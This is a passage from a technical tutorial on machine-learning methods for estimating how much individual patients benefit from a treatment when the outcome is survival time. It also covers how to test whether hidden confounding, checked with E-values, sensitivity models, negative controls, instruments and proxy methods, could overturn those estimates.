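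To compare treatments A and B, the analyst runs the network twice on a patient's data, once with each treatment, and subtracts the output for B from the output for A. The difference, $h(x,A) - h(x,B)$, is the logarithm of the patient's predicted HR, and a negative value favours A. Katzman and colleagues tested treatment recommendations made this way with an agreement comparison, which has its own problems.

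Because both treatments share one baseline hazard, the two survival curves are related by $S_A(t) = S_B(t)^{\text{HR}}$. With an HR of 0.75, survival of 62% under B becomes 70% under A, and 90% becomes 92.4%. The same treatment therefore has higher predicted survival throughout follow-up, so DeepSurv cannot represent an operation that causes extra deaths in the first month but prevents deaths later.

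The loss also rewards the network for ranking patients by risk, and treatment often contributes little to that risk. Schrod and colleagues simulated patients with randomly assigned treatment and strongly non-linear effects. DeepSurv had one of the best C-indices, but its treatment recommendations were right no more often than treating everyone, which was right for about 64% of patients.

### Separate models and BITES

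An alternative is to fit one survival model to the patients who received A and another to those who received B, then subtract the predictions. Machine learning researchers call this a T-learner. It works with any survival model, and each treatment gets its own baseline hazard, so the predicted survival curves can cross. But neither model uses the other group's data. If 250 patients received A and 4,750 received B, the A model must estimate how age and stage affect survival from only 250 patients, although the data on the other 4,750 contain much of that information. The difference between the predictions also includes the errors of both models, which can look like variation in the treatment effect.

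BITES is a compromise. Its first layers process all patients together and turn characteristics $x$ into an internal description $\Phi(x)$. Two separate sets of layers, or heads, then predict the Cox risk under each treatment. The loss has three parts:

$$q\,L_{\text{Cox}}^{B} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{Cox}}^{A} + \alpha\, D(\Phi_A, \Phi_B).$$

B is the control treatment, $q$ is the share of patients who received B, and each treatment's Cox loss covers only the patients who received that treatment. The balancing penalty $D$ measures how far the descriptions of A patients are from those of B patients. It uses a smoothed Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points of one group must move to reproduce the other. If $\Phi$ were a single number, with A patients at 2 and 3 and B patients at 0 and 1, the unsmoothed distance would be 2. The analyst sets $\alpha$, and a value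 of zero removes the penalty.

BITES estimates a separate baseline hazard for each treatment, so the survival curves for different treatments can cross, but it still assumes proportional hazards among patients on the same treatment. Schrod and colleagues recommend the treatment with the longer predicted median survival. In their simulations with simple linear effects, two ordinary Cox models did slightly better than BITES. With non-linear effects and treatment that depended on patient characteristics, BITES's recommendations were correct most often when it had at least 1,200 training patients, but with 600, no method did better than treating everyone.

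### SurvITE: a hazard for every interval

Curth and colleagues do without the Cox model. SurvITE divides follow-up into intervals and has a separate head for each combination of treatment and interval. Each head estimates the probability of dying in that interval for a patient who is still alive and in follow-up when it begins. Multiplying the chances of getting through each interval gives the survival curve,

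$$S_a(t \mid x) = \prod_{k \le t}\big(1 - \lambda_a(k \mid x)\big).$$

If the yearly hazards under A are 10%, 8%, 6%, 5% and 5%, five-year survival is $0.90 \times 0.92 \times 0.94 \times 0.95 \times 0.95$, or about 70%. Hazards may rise and fall in any pattern.

For training, each patient becomes a series of yes-or-no records, one per interval. Someone who dies in year three contributes "survived", "survived", "died", and someone who leaves the study after year two contributes "survived", "survived". The loss averages the prediction errors over the patients at risk in each treatment and interval, then adds up these averages. A late interval with ten patients on treatment A therefore counts as much as an early one with a thousand, which may make the network erratic when one group is small.

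The patients from whom a head learns differ from the full population for three reasons. Doctors chose who received the treatment, some kinds of patient drop out sooner, and some die sooner. The last applies even in a randomised trial, because an effective treatment keeps more frail patients alive, the same selection that complicates the HR. SurvITE's balancing penalty therefore compares the patients at risk in each interval, on each treatment, with everyone at time zero:

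$$\beta \sum_{a}\sum_{t} \text{Wass}\big(\Phi_{\text{everyone at time zero}},\ \Phi_{\text{at risk at } t \text{ on } a}\big).$$

In a simulation with all three distortions, this penalty reduced the typical error in the estimated effect on RMST up to time 20 from 0.93 to 0.70 time units. A penalty that only made the treatment groups alike at time zero gave an error of 1.02, no better than no penalty. On records of twins, where being the heavier twin was the "treatment", the reduction was proportionally smaller, from 2.80 to 2.53 days over a 30-day horizon.

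### What balancing does and does not do

In BITES and SurvITE, the adjustment for confounding comes from predicting survival given the recorded characteristics, as it does in an ordinary Cox model, and not from the balancing penalty. The head for A learns mainly from the kinds of patient who received A, so it may predict badly for others. The penalty can help it predict for them by making the treatment groups look similar in the shared description $\Phi$. If frailty that nobody recorded influenced doctors' choice of treatment, the groups may still differ in frailty even when $\Phi$ looks perfectly balanced.

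Too strong a penalty can bias predictions that would otherwise be unbiased. In the earlier example, doctors gave a useless therapy to 80% of fit patients and 20% of frail ones. A network can perfectly balance its description of the treated and untreated patients by leaving out fitness. It then compares mortality of 28% among the treated with 52% among the untreated, and predicts a benefit of 24 percentage points for everybody. A network that kept fitness would compare patients of the same fitness and correctly find no effect.

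Curth and colleagues guard against this by choosing $\beta$ so that survival predictions stay accurate. That should protect strong predictors of survival, but a variable that affects survival modestly and treatment choice heavily could still be discarded. Retraining the network with no penalty and then with increasingly large ones is a useful check. If the predicted effects move towards the unadjusted difference between the groups as the penalty grows, the network is probably discarding confounders.

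The simulation in which BITES did best favoured it, because the variables that determined treatment had no effect on survival and the network lost no useful information by ignoring them. SurvITE's errors of 0.93 and 0.70 come from a similar design. Curth and colleagues also simulated data in which the same variables affected both treatment choice and survival. The penalty still helped, which they attribute partly to the network dropping other, irrelevant variables.

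### Cox mixtures with hidden groups

A Cox mixture assumes that patients belong to a small number of groups that nobody has recorded, such as undiscovered subtypes of a tumour. Each group has its own baseline hazard and its own treatment effect, and a network estimates the probability $p_k(x)$ that a patient with characteristics $x$ belongs to group $k$. Her predicted curve is the weighted average

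$$S_a(t \mid x) = \sum_k p_k(x)\, S_{k,a}(t \mid x).$$

The algorithm repeatedly estimates each past patient's group probabilities from her characteristics and outcome, then refits the groups' hazards using those probabilities as weights. Each group follows a Cox model, but the overall curves need not have proportional hazards because they average over groups.

Suppose the model gives the example patient an equal chance of belonging to either of two groups. In one, five-year survival is 84% under either treatment; in the other, it is 56% under A and 40% under B. The averages are still 70% under A and 62% under B. This split, in which half of such patients gain 16 points from A and the rest gain nothing, depends on the assumed number of groups and the assumed Cox form within each, and other splits could fit the same two curves. Until a test can identify her group, her estimated benefit is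 still 8 points.

### Causal survival forests

The methods so far predict survival under each treatment and then subtract. A causal survival forest estimates the difference directly. Each of its many trees repeatedly splits the patients at whatever characteristic makes the treatment effect differ most between the two branches. For a new patient, the forest gives past patients weights $\alpha_i(x)$ according to how often they end up in the same final branch as she does. Without censoring, the estimate is then

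$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,(W_i - \hat e_i)(Y_i - \hat m_i)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,(W_i - \hat e_i)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is 1 for treatment A and 0 for B, $\hat e_i$ is the propensity score, $Y_i$ is the outcome, such as survival up to five years, and $\hat m_i$ is the outcome expected from the patient's characteristics alone. The formula asks whether patients who received A unexpectedly also lived unexpectedly long. The survival version adds a correction for censoring.

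Subtracting the expected treatment and outcome makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in either model. But when doctors' choices are almost entirely predictable, $W_i - \hat e_i$ is close to zero and little information remains. The forest also needs a fixed outcome and horizon, and it estimates only the difference between treatments. As Curth and colleagues point out, doctors may also want predicted survival under each treatment, to weigh a benefit against the patient's underlying risk.

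### The Deep Survival Learner and its pseudo-outcomes

Sun, Kang and Li (2026), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Survival Outcomes via a Deep Survival Learner*, also estimate the difference directly, but with a neural network and for many time points at once. They first compute a pseudo-outcome for every past patient: a number whose average, among patients with the same characteristics, equals the CATE. For survival to a given time it is $\varphi = \pi_A - \pi_B$, with

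$$\pi_a = S_a(x) + \frac{1(W=a)}{e_a(x)}\left(\frac{Y}{G_a(x)} - S_a(x)\right).$$

$S_a$ is predicted survival under $a$, $e_a$ is the probability of receiving $a$, and $G_a$ is the probability of remaining uncensored until that time. $1(W=a)$ is 1 if the patient received $a$ and 0 otherwise. $Y$ is 1 if she was alive and still in follow-up at that time, and 0 otherwise. The formula corrects the model's prediction using her observed outcome on the treatment she received.

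For patients like the one in the example, predicted five-year survival is 0.70 under A and 0.62 under B. Suppose 80% of them receive A and the chance of remaining uncensored is 0.9. For one who received A and was alive at five years,

$$\varphi = (0.70 - 0.62) + \frac{1/0.9 - 0.70}{0.8} = 0.08 + 0.514 = 0.594.$$

This does not mean that A raised her chance of survival by 59 points. If all three models are right and the chance of remaining uncensored is the same under B, these patients have one of four values:

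| Treatment and status at five years | Pseudo-outcome | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| A, alive and in follow-up | 0.594 | 50.4% |
| A, died or left | −0.795 | 29.6% |
| B, alive and in follow-up | −2.376 | 11.2% |
| B, died or left | 3.180 | 8.8% |

None of the values is near the true effect of 0.08, and the two for patients on B lie outside the possible range from −1 to 1, but their weighted average is exactly 0.08. The values have a standard deviation of about 1.37, so their average over 100 identical patients would have a standard error of 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 4,700 identical patients. No dataset has that many, so the method fits a regression that pools information from similar patients.

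The full procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the patients into, say, five parts.
2. For each part, fit the survival, treatment and censoring models on the other four, so that no patient influences her own predictions. This is called cross-fitting.
3. Compute every patient's pseudo-outcome at each chosen time $t_1, \dots, t_J$.
4. Train a network with one output per time to minimise the average squared gap between its outputs and the pseudo-outcomes.

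The pseudo-outcome is doubly robust, meaning its average is correct if either the survival model or the propensity is correct. Suppose true survival under A is 0.70 and the true propensity is 0.8. If the survival model predicts 0.60 but the propensity is right, the average of $\pi_A$ is $0.60 + (0.8/0.8)(0.70 - 0.60) = 0.70$. If the propensity is wrong but the survival model is right, the correction averages zero and the average is again 0.70. If the survival model predicts 0.60 and the estimated propensity is 0.6, both are wrong and the average is $0.60 + (0.8/0.6)(0.10) = 0.733$.

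This protection does not cover errors in the censoring model. If 80% of patients on A remain uncensored but the model assumes 90%, the average of $\pi_A$ falls by $0.70 \times 0.1/0.9$, or 7.8 points, which removes almost all of A's estimated benefit. The same error under both treatments would mostly cancel out, so dropout that differs between treatments is the greater danger. Double robustness also does not protect against hidden confounding, poor overlap or dropout that depends on unrecorded prognosis.

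Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets with 800 training patients and 30 characteristics, always with a correct censoring model. When all the models were correct, the method's average bias at one time point was close to zero, but its mean squared error was 0.077, which corresponds to a typical error of 28 percentage points in a patient's predicted effect. The method clearly outperformed the others when the treatment model was wrong. When the survival model was wrong, a doubly robust method built on regression trees had a lower mean squared error at every number of time points. With 100 time points, for example, its error was 0.088, compared with 0.114 for Sun and colleagues' method.

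### Uncertainty intervals

A predicted benefit is of little use to a doctor without a measure of its precision. DeepSurv, BITES and SurvITE produce only point estimates by default. Retraining them on resampled patient data shows how unstable the predictions are, but it does not reveal bias that every retrained network shares.

*Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Deep Survival Learners* (Ghosal, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends the Deep Survival Learner to produce confidence intervals. The method trains about a thousand networks on random subsets of the patients, averages their predictions, and estimates the uncertainty from how the predictions vary with which patients are included. Each network describes the effect as a smooth curve over time. In simulations, using a smooth curve barely changed the accuracy of the estimated effect at any one time, but it made estimates of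 how the effect changes over time far more accurate.

With 3,000 simulated patients, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, even when either the treatment model or the survival model was wrong. However, their average length was 1.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is too wide for a doctor to base a decision on.

Both papers analyse chemotherapy in the Boston Lung Cancer Study, and their results show how uncertain such estimates are. Sun and colleagues used 784 patients and reported, without intervals, that chemotherapy raised ten-year survival by 9.7 percentage points in women but lowered it by 2.8 points in men. Ghosal and colleagues used 936 patients. For a 65-year-old man, they estimated a three-year survival benefit of 20 points in stage II (95% interval −3 to 41) and 15 points in stage III (−9 to 37). The interval for the difference between the stages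 ran from −28 to 38 points, and the intervals for differences by age, body mass index and smoking also included zero.

The two analyses also disagree about the size of the benefit. For a man with stage II disease and otherwise fairly typical characteristics, the five-year estimate is 2.7 points in the first and 19.3 in the second. Differences in patient selection and modelling may explain the gap, but it is far too large for either number to guide treatment. Both analyses measure survival from diagnosis, although chemotherapy begins later, so immortal time may have inflated the estimated benefit. None of the intervals accounts for this bias or for hidden confounding.

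### Head-to-head comparisons

Authors usually find that their own method performs best in their simulations. SurvITE outperformed every competitor in the paper that introduced it, but it chose treatments worst of all the methods in one of the simulations in the BITES paper. Comparisons by researchers who are not promoting any of the methods deserve more weight.

In *Estimating heterogeneous survival treatment effect in observational data using machine learning*, Hu, Ji and Li (2020) compared 12 methods in simulated studies of 500 or 5,000 patients, each with ten characteristics. They fitted every method, including DeepSurv, separately to each treatment group. They varied overlap, the complexity of the effects, the censoring rate and whether hazards were proportional, and measured the error in each patient's predicted difference in median survival. The table gives the results for 5,000 patients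 with strong overlap, 20% censoring and interactions between characteristics.

| Method | Error, proportional hazards | Error, non-proportional hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regression trees (BART) | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Random survival forest | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| DeepSurv | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Linear Cox model | 2.98 | 4.86 |

The linear Cox model failed mainly because the simulated relationships were curved. The flexible methods differed little from one another. BART, which adds up many small decision trees, had the lowest error overall, ahead of the deep networks, and its advantage grew as overlap weakened. Its uncertainty intervals came close to their nominal coverage when overlap was at least moderate. Hu and colleagues gave every method all the confounders, so the reported errors understate those to expect with real records.

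*SurvHTE-Bench* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 53 variants of existing methods on 40 synthetic datasets, each with 5,000 training patients described by five characteristics. The datasets combine five patterns of survival and censoring with eight causal settings, including randomised treatment, hidden confounding, failed overlap and dropout related to prognosis. The comparison did not test BITES or Cox mixtures.

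DeepSurv with treatment as an input had the best average rank, 5.17 out of 53. This seems to contradict its poor results in the BITES simulation. The reason may be that a single network tends to understate how much effects vary between patients, which helps when the data are noisy but hurts when the variation is large. DeepSurv's advantage was greatest in one of the heavily censored scenarios. Double machine learning did best when there was little censoring. It fills in the missing survival times, then relates deviations from predicted treatment to deviations from predicted survival, as the forest formula above does.

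The ranking of methods changed when only 5% of patients received the treatment, about 250 in each training set. Double machine learning then had an average rank of 1.8 among 11 families of methods, while separate survival models came last with 9.0, alongside SurvITE. Causal survival forests ranked fourth overall but dropped sharply when overlap was the only assumption that failed.

These ranks don't show whether the best method was good enough. In one scenario with more than 70% censoring, almost every method made large errors in estimating even the average effect. The choice of horizon probably contributed, because Noroozizadeh and colleagues measured RMST up to the longest observed time, when few patients remain in follow-up. A method that keeps its rank under hidden confounding has also not corrected for that confounding.

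The differences also shrank on more realistic data. In five datasets that combined real intensive-care characteristics with simulated outcomes, all the errors ranged from 7.89 to 8.01. On the twin records, double machine learning fell from near the top to last. An analyst should therefore fit at least two methods of different design, and treat large differences between their estimates for the same patient as a reason to withhold advice. The table lists suggested starting points.

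| Method | Data it suits | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Cox models with few variables | A few hundred patients; simple, roughly linear relationships | Misses curved relationships and interactions unless the analyst adds them |
| DeepSurv with treatment as an input | Thousands of patients, heavy censoring, roughly proportional hazards | Curves cannot cross; may understate differences in effect between patients |
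| Separate random survival forests or BART | Many patients and deaths on every treatment | Unreliable when one treatment group is small |
| BITES | More than about 1,000 patients; treatment choice driven largely by variables that barely affect survival | A strong penalty can discard a confounder |
| SurvITE | Changing hazards and recorded reasons for dropout, with many patients at risk throughout | Did badly with 5% treated |
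| Cox mixture | Medical grounds to expect a few distinct hidden subtypes | The groups depend on the assumed model; absent from both comparisons |
| Causal survival forest | Good overlap and one fixed horizon | Gives only the difference; sensitive to failed overlap |
| Double machine learning with filled-in survival times | Little censoring, or one small treatment group | Came last on the twin records |
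| Deep Survival Learner | Good overlap, several horizons, well-understood dropout | Needs a correct censoring model; intervals can be too wide to use |

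## Testing how far hidden confounding could change the answer

Hidden confounding can make any method in the table give wrong results with no sign of error, so analysts need separate ways to look for it and to judge how much it could change the model's treatment recommendations.

### Why more data cannot settle the question

Suppose 2,000 patients have the same recorded characteristics. Of the 1,000 who received a treatment, 580 were alive at five years, compared with 420 of the 1,000 who did not. One explanation is that the two groups were alike and the treatment raises five-year survival from 42% to 58%.

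Another explanation is that the treatment does nothing. Fit patients have five-year survival of 70% with or without it, and frail patients have 30%. Nobody recorded frailty, but doctors noticed it and mostly treated the fit, so 70% of the treated patients were fit and only 30% of the untreated. Survival was then

$$\text{treated: } 0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 58\%, \qquad \text{untreated: } 0.3 \times 70\% + 0.7 \times 30\% = 42\%.$$

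The records are identical in both cases. A million more patients would make the two percentages more precise, but they would still be 58% and 42% whether or not the treatment works. More data only brings a confounded estimate closer to the wrong value (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2025, *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*). A randomised trial would distinguish the two cases, since a useless treatment would give 50% survival in both arms. So when registry studies and trials disagree, hidden confounding is one possible reason.

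The records lack two numbers: $q$, the share of treated patients who would have survived without treatment, and $r$, the share of untreated patients who would have survived with it. The average effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(58\% - q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - 42\%).$$

If the treatment works as in the first explanation, $q$ is 42% and $r$ is 58%, and the effect is 16 points. If it is useless, $q$ is 58% and $r$ is 42%, and the effect is zero. Without further assumptions, $q$ and $r$ could each be anything from 0% to 100%, so the effect could be anything from −42 to +58 points. This range is 100 points wide however large the dataset is. Sensitivity analysis narrows it by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden confounder can be.

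### E-values

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed that every study of this kind report an E-value or some other sensitivity analysis. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need to have with both treatment and outcome, beyond the measured variables, to account for the whole observed association. In the frailty example, untreated patients die 58/42 = 1.38 times as often as treated ones, so

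$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.38 + \sqrt{1.38 \times 0.38} \approx 2.1.$$

Frailty is a little stronger than this. Frail patients are 70/30 = 2.33 times as likely to die as fit ones, and untreated patients are 2.33 times as likely to be frail as treated ones. The most that a confounder of this strength could multiply the death ratio by is

$$B = \frac{RR_{UD}\, RR_{EU}}{RR_{UD} + RR_{EU} - 1} = \frac{2.33 \times 2.33}{2.33 + 2.33 - 1} \approx 1.48,$$

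where $RR_{UD}$ is the confounder's risk ratio with death and $RR_{EU}$ its risk ratio with treatment. Frailty produced a ratio of only 1.38. It would have produced 1.48 if all the untreated patients and 43% of the treated had been frail. The E-value is therefore a minimum. A confounder with both risk ratios below 2.1 could not explain the whole difference, while a stronger one could but might not.

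VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. In their example, the risk ratio for childhood leukaemia with breastfeeding is 0.80 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.91). The p-value is below 0.001, but the E-values are only 1.8 for the estimate and 1.4 for the interval, and VanderWeele and Ding consider a confounder of strength 1.4 plausible.

An E-value means little without the list of variables the analyst adjusted for. An E-value of 2 is more reassuring in a study that adjusted for organ function and general fitness than in one that adjusted only for age and stage, because a hidden confounder would have to act independently of more variables. The E-value also depends on whether the analyst compares deaths or survivors. For the earlier patient, with 70% survival under A and 62% under B, it is 1.85 for deaths (38/30) and 1.51 for survivors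 (70/62).

Hazard ratios need converting when the event is common. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives an approximation for outcomes that affect at least 15% of patients:

$$RR \approx \frac{1 - 0.5^{\sqrt{HR}}}{1 - 0.5^{\sqrt{1/HR}}}.$$

An HR of 0.75, inverted to 1.33, converts to a risk ratio of 1.22, which gives an E-value of 1.74. Analysts who put 1.33 straight into the E-value formula would get 2.0 and overstate how robust the result is.

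### False differences in benefit

Hidden confounding, like immortal time, can create false differences in benefit between patients. Suppose doctors give the useless treatment mainly to fit patients among the old, as in the example, but mainly to frail patients among the young, because they treat young people only when they look seriously ill. Among the young, 30% of the treated and 70% of the untreated are fit. The treatment then appears to raise survival by 16 points in old patients and lower it by 16 points in young ones. Doctors who followed a model trained on these data would treat all the old patients and none of the young ones.

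If the two age groups are the same size, the average estimated effect is zero, which is correct. The model would then match a randomised trial's overall result, but its advice would have no basis in either group.

When the treatment's effect is the same for fit and frail patients, the bias within a subgroup is

$$(\text{fit share of treated} - \text{fit share of untreated}) \times (\text{survival if fit} - \text{survival if frail}).$$

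Hidden confounding can make a treatment's effect appear to vary between subgroups even if doctors select patients in the same way in each one. If frailty is 40 percentage points less common among treated patients than untreated patients in every subgroup, the bias is 24 points in a subgroup where frailty lowers survival by 60 points, and 4 points in one where it lowers survival by 10.

*Progression-free survival outcomes of PARP inhibitors in ovarian cancer* (2026) applies an E-value to a difference between subgroups. The study examined whether the benefit of PARP inhibitors, a class of cancer drug, varied with a measure of organ vulnerability, and the E-value for that variation was 3.5. According to the paper, the result could still be confounded by doctors' prescribing preferences and patients' performance status, a standard rating of how well they manage daily activities.

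Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that confounding doesn't always change decisions, because a decision-maker may need only to rank patients correctly. Suppose treatment truly adds 2 percentage points to one patient's chance of survival and 10 to another's, and confounding inflates the estimates by 3 and 12 points. The estimates of 5 and 22 are badly wrong, but their order is right. That is enough for an advertiser who wants to target the 10% of customers with the largest effects. A patient, however, needs to know whether her own benefit outweighs the side effects, so the size of the effect also matters. The order is also less reliable in medicine, because frailty may distort estimates most in old and ill patients, who don't necessarily benefit most from treatment.

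### The marginal sensitivity model

The marginal sensitivity model limits how far a hidden confounder could have changed a patient's odds of treatment. With $e(x)$ for the propensity score based on the records and $e(x,u)$ for the true probability of treatment given the hidden confounder $u$ as well, it assumes

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

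A $\Gamma$ of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the frailty example, doctors treated half of all patients, so the overall odds of treatment were 1. They treated 70% of fit patients, which raises the odds to 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and 30% of frail patients, which lowers the odds by the same factor, so $\Gamma$ is 2.33.

Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding*, apply the model to survival curves and RMST. They use the fact that a limit on treatment odds also limits how much the treated and untreated groups could differ in their outcomes under the same treatment. If a share $p_A$ of the patients who received A survived, the share $r$ of the other patients who would have survived under A must satisfy

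$$\max\!\left(\frac{p_A}{\Gamma},\; 1-\Gamma(1-p_A)\right) \le r \le \min\!\left(\Gamma p_A,\; 1-\frac{1-p_A}{\Gamma}\right).$$

Survival if everyone received A is then $e\,p_A + (1-e)\,r$, and the same steps give a range for B. The lowest possible effect is the lowest value for A minus the highest for B, and the highest possible effect is the highest value for A minus the lowest for B.

Take the patient with 70% survival under A and 62% under B, and suppose half of similar patients received each treatment. With $\Gamma = 1.1$, $r$ lies between 67% and 72.7%, so survival under A lies between 68.5% and 71.4%. Survival under B lies between 60.1% and 63.7%, so the effect is between 4.8 and 11.3 percentage points.

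To turn the range into advice, doctors and patients agree on the smallest benefit $\delta$ that would justify A's side effects. The model recommends A if the whole range lies above $\delta$, B if the whole range lies below it, and otherwise returns "undecided". The table uses a $\delta$ of 3 points and adds a low-risk patient with predicted survival of 92% under A and 91% under B.

| $\Gamma$ | Effect, 70% v 62% | Advice | Effect, 92% v 91% | Advice |
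|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | A | 1 | B |
| 1.1 | 4.8 to 11.3 | A | 0.2 to 1.8 | B |
| 1.25 | 0.5 to 15.8 | Undecided | −0.9 to 2.9 | B |
| 1.5 | −5.8 to 22.5 | Undecided | −2.5 to 4.6 | Undecided |

If A is chemotherapy and B is no treatment, these answers mean "treat", "do not treat" and "undecided". The ranges do not include sampling error, which would widen them further.

In the frailty example, the range first includes zero at $\Gamma = 1.38$, well below the E-value of 2.1. The two figures are compatible because the E-value is defined for a confounder that is equally strongly associated with treatment and survival, whereas the marginal sensitivity model puts no limit on how strongly the confounder affects survival.

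For a given $\Gamma$, the lowest RMST that patients on B could have had under A comes from giving more weight to the A patients who died soonest. With $\Gamma = 1.5$, the 40% who died soonest get a weight of 1.5 and the other 60% get a weight of two-thirds. Baitairian and colleagues correct for censoring with weights, but they assume that the hidden confounder does not affect dropout. If frail patients also leave follow-up sooner, the true range is wider than the calculated one.

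### How strong a confounder is plausible?

Analysts can't determine $\Gamma$ from the records, but they can compare a proposed value with the influence of the variables they measured. They leave out one variable, re-estimate the propensity scores, and note the largest change in any patient's odds of treatment.

Baitairian and colleagues tested this in 5,735 intensive care patients, some of whom had a right heart catheter, a thin tube that measures pressures in the heart. Adjusted survival was lower with the catheter, but at 30 days the range for its effect included zero once $\Gamma$ reached about 1.2. The measured variables had a median strength of 1.63, and only eight were below that critical value. An unrecorded variable weaker than most of the recorded ones could therefore account for the apparent harm.

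They also analysed the 686 German breast cancer patients on whom Schrod and colleagues had tested treatment recommendations. Adding hormone therapy appeared to improve five-year recurrence-free survival, but the range of possible effects included zero once $\Gamma$ reached 1.35 to 1.58, depending on the method. An expert had earlier judged that any hidden confounder was probably weaker than tumour size. Tumour size had a strength of 2.05, so a weaker confounder could still be strong enough to explain the apparent benefit. Hormone therapy may well work, since other trials support it, but these records alone do not establish the benefit.

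Hu and Westling (2025), in *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes*, limit the confounder's links with both treatment and survival. The true effect on survival to a given time differs from the estimate by at most

$$\sqrt{\psi\,\tau\; s_T\,\frac{s_A}{1-s_A}}.$$

Here $s_T$ is the share of the remaining variation in survival that the confounder explains, and $s_A$ is a similar measure for treatment choice. The analyst calculates $\psi$ and $\tau$ from the records. In the frailty example, a confounder that scored 15% on both measures could erase the 16-point benefit, and frailty scores 14% and 16%.

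Hu and Westling applied this to 1,547 patients with aggressive cancer of the parotid, a salivary gland, and no obvious spread to the neck. Surgery to remove lymph nodes from the neck appeared to raise one-year survival by 5.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.7). A hidden confounder scoring 3.2% on both measures could reduce this estimate to zero, and one scoring 0.8% could make it statistically insignificant. Every measured variable was strong enough to make the estimate insignificant, but only one, the patient's other cancer treatments, was strong enough to reduce it to zero.

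These comparisons help only if the missing variable resembles the measured ones. If doctors decide mainly on how robust a patient looks and nobody writes that down, the missing variable could be a stronger confounder than anything in the records. The analyst should therefore ask the doctors what they based their treatment choices on before settling on a plausible $\Gamma$.

### Negative controls

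A negative control outcome is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the hidden confounder can. Suppose influenza kills 2% of fit patients and 10% of frail ones, and the treatment has no effect on influenza. In the frailty example, influenza then kills 4.4% of treated patients and 7.6% of untreated ones. If a model estimates from this difference that the treatment prevents influenza deaths, the estimate reflects confounding. Deaths from cardiovascular disease can serve the same purpose in a cancer study, provided the treatments do not affect the heart or blood vessels. An effective cancer treatment also gives patients more time to die of other causes, so the comparison is clearest early in follow-up.

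A negative control exposure is something that cannot affect survival but is associated with the hidden confounder. Attendance at routine eye tests before diagnosis could be one, because fit patients may attend more often. If attendance still predicts cancer survival after adjustment for the variables in the records, the records are probably missing something about fitness.

Both checks replace the assumption of no hidden confounding with the assumptions that the control has no causal link with the treatment or outcome in question and that it shares the important hidden confounders. A failed check is a clear warning if the control is valid, but a passed check is weaker evidence because the control may not depend on the confounder that matters. Developers of a recommender should run these checks within each subgroup for which the model gives advice, since opposite biases can cancel out in the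 whole dataset.

### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable influences which treatment a patient receives but is otherwise unrelated to survival. Suppose two hospitals admit the same mix of patients, half of them fit, but one gives the treatment to 70% and the other to 30%. Comparing the hospitals avoids comparing fit patients with frail ones. The estimated effect is

$$\frac{\text{survival at hospital 1} - \text{survival at hospital 2}}{\text{share treated at hospital 1} - \text{share treated at hospital 2}}.$$

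If the treatment has no effect, both hospitals have 50% survival and the estimate is zero. If it adds 16 points for everyone, the hospitals' survival rates differ by 6.4 points, and dividing by 0.4 gives an estimate of 16 points.

The analyst assumes that the hospitals' patients are comparable and that their care differs only in this treatment, but does not assume that doctors' choices within a hospital are unconfounded. Small violations of these assumptions cause large errors. If the first hospital's nursing alone raises survival by 2 points, the estimate is wrong by 5 points. If the hospitals' treatment rates differed by only 10 percentage points, the same nursing effect would cause an error of 20 points.

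When effects vary between patients, the analyst usually also assumes that no patient would receive the treatment only at the hospital that uses it less. The result is then the average effect for patients whose treatment depends on the hospital they attend. Nobody can identify all of these patients, so the result is hard to use when advising one patient.

Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* that adjusting for an instrument as if it were an ordinary patient characteristic can increase both bias and variance. The adjustment removes differences in treatment that are unrelated to hidden confounders, so hidden confounders account for a larger share of the differences that remain between similar patients.

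### Proxy methods

Proxy methods, also called proximal causal inference, use a negative control exposure and a negative control outcome together to correct for a confounder as well as detect it. Suppose grip strength before treatment averages 30 kg in fit patients and 20 kg in frail ones. In the frailty example, it would then average 27 kg in the treated and 23 kg in the untreated. The analyst needs to know how much difference in survival goes with this 4 kg gap, and can estimate it using eye-test attendance.

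Suppose half the treated patients attended eye tests, and 80% of those who attended were fit, compared with 60% of those who did not. Survival is 62% among those who attended and 54% among those who did not, and average grip strength is 28 kg and 26 kg respectively. Since eye tests do not affect survival, the 8-point survival gap must come from the difference in fitness. Average grip strength differs by 2 kg, so each kilogram corresponds to 4 points of survival. The 4 kg gap between treated and untreated patients therefore accounts for 16 points, the whole apparent benefit of treatment.

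In practice, analysts do this with two regressions. The first predicts the grip-strength proxy from treatment, the eye-test proxy and the recorded characteristics. The second predicts the outcome from treatment, the recorded characteristics and the first regression's prediction. *Regression-based proximal causal inference for right-censored time-to-event data* (Li, Linderman and colleagues, 2024) extends the procedure to censored survival times with a model in which each factor adds to the hazard instead of multiplying it.

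Li and colleagues also report an earlier analysis of the heart catheter data. The catheter shortened survival over the first 30 days by an estimated 1.25 days (standard error 0.28) with ordinary regression and 1.80 days (standard error 0.43) with the proxy method. The larger estimate is surprising because the usual concern was that doctors gave catheters to sicker patients, and removing that bias should have made the apparent harm smaller.

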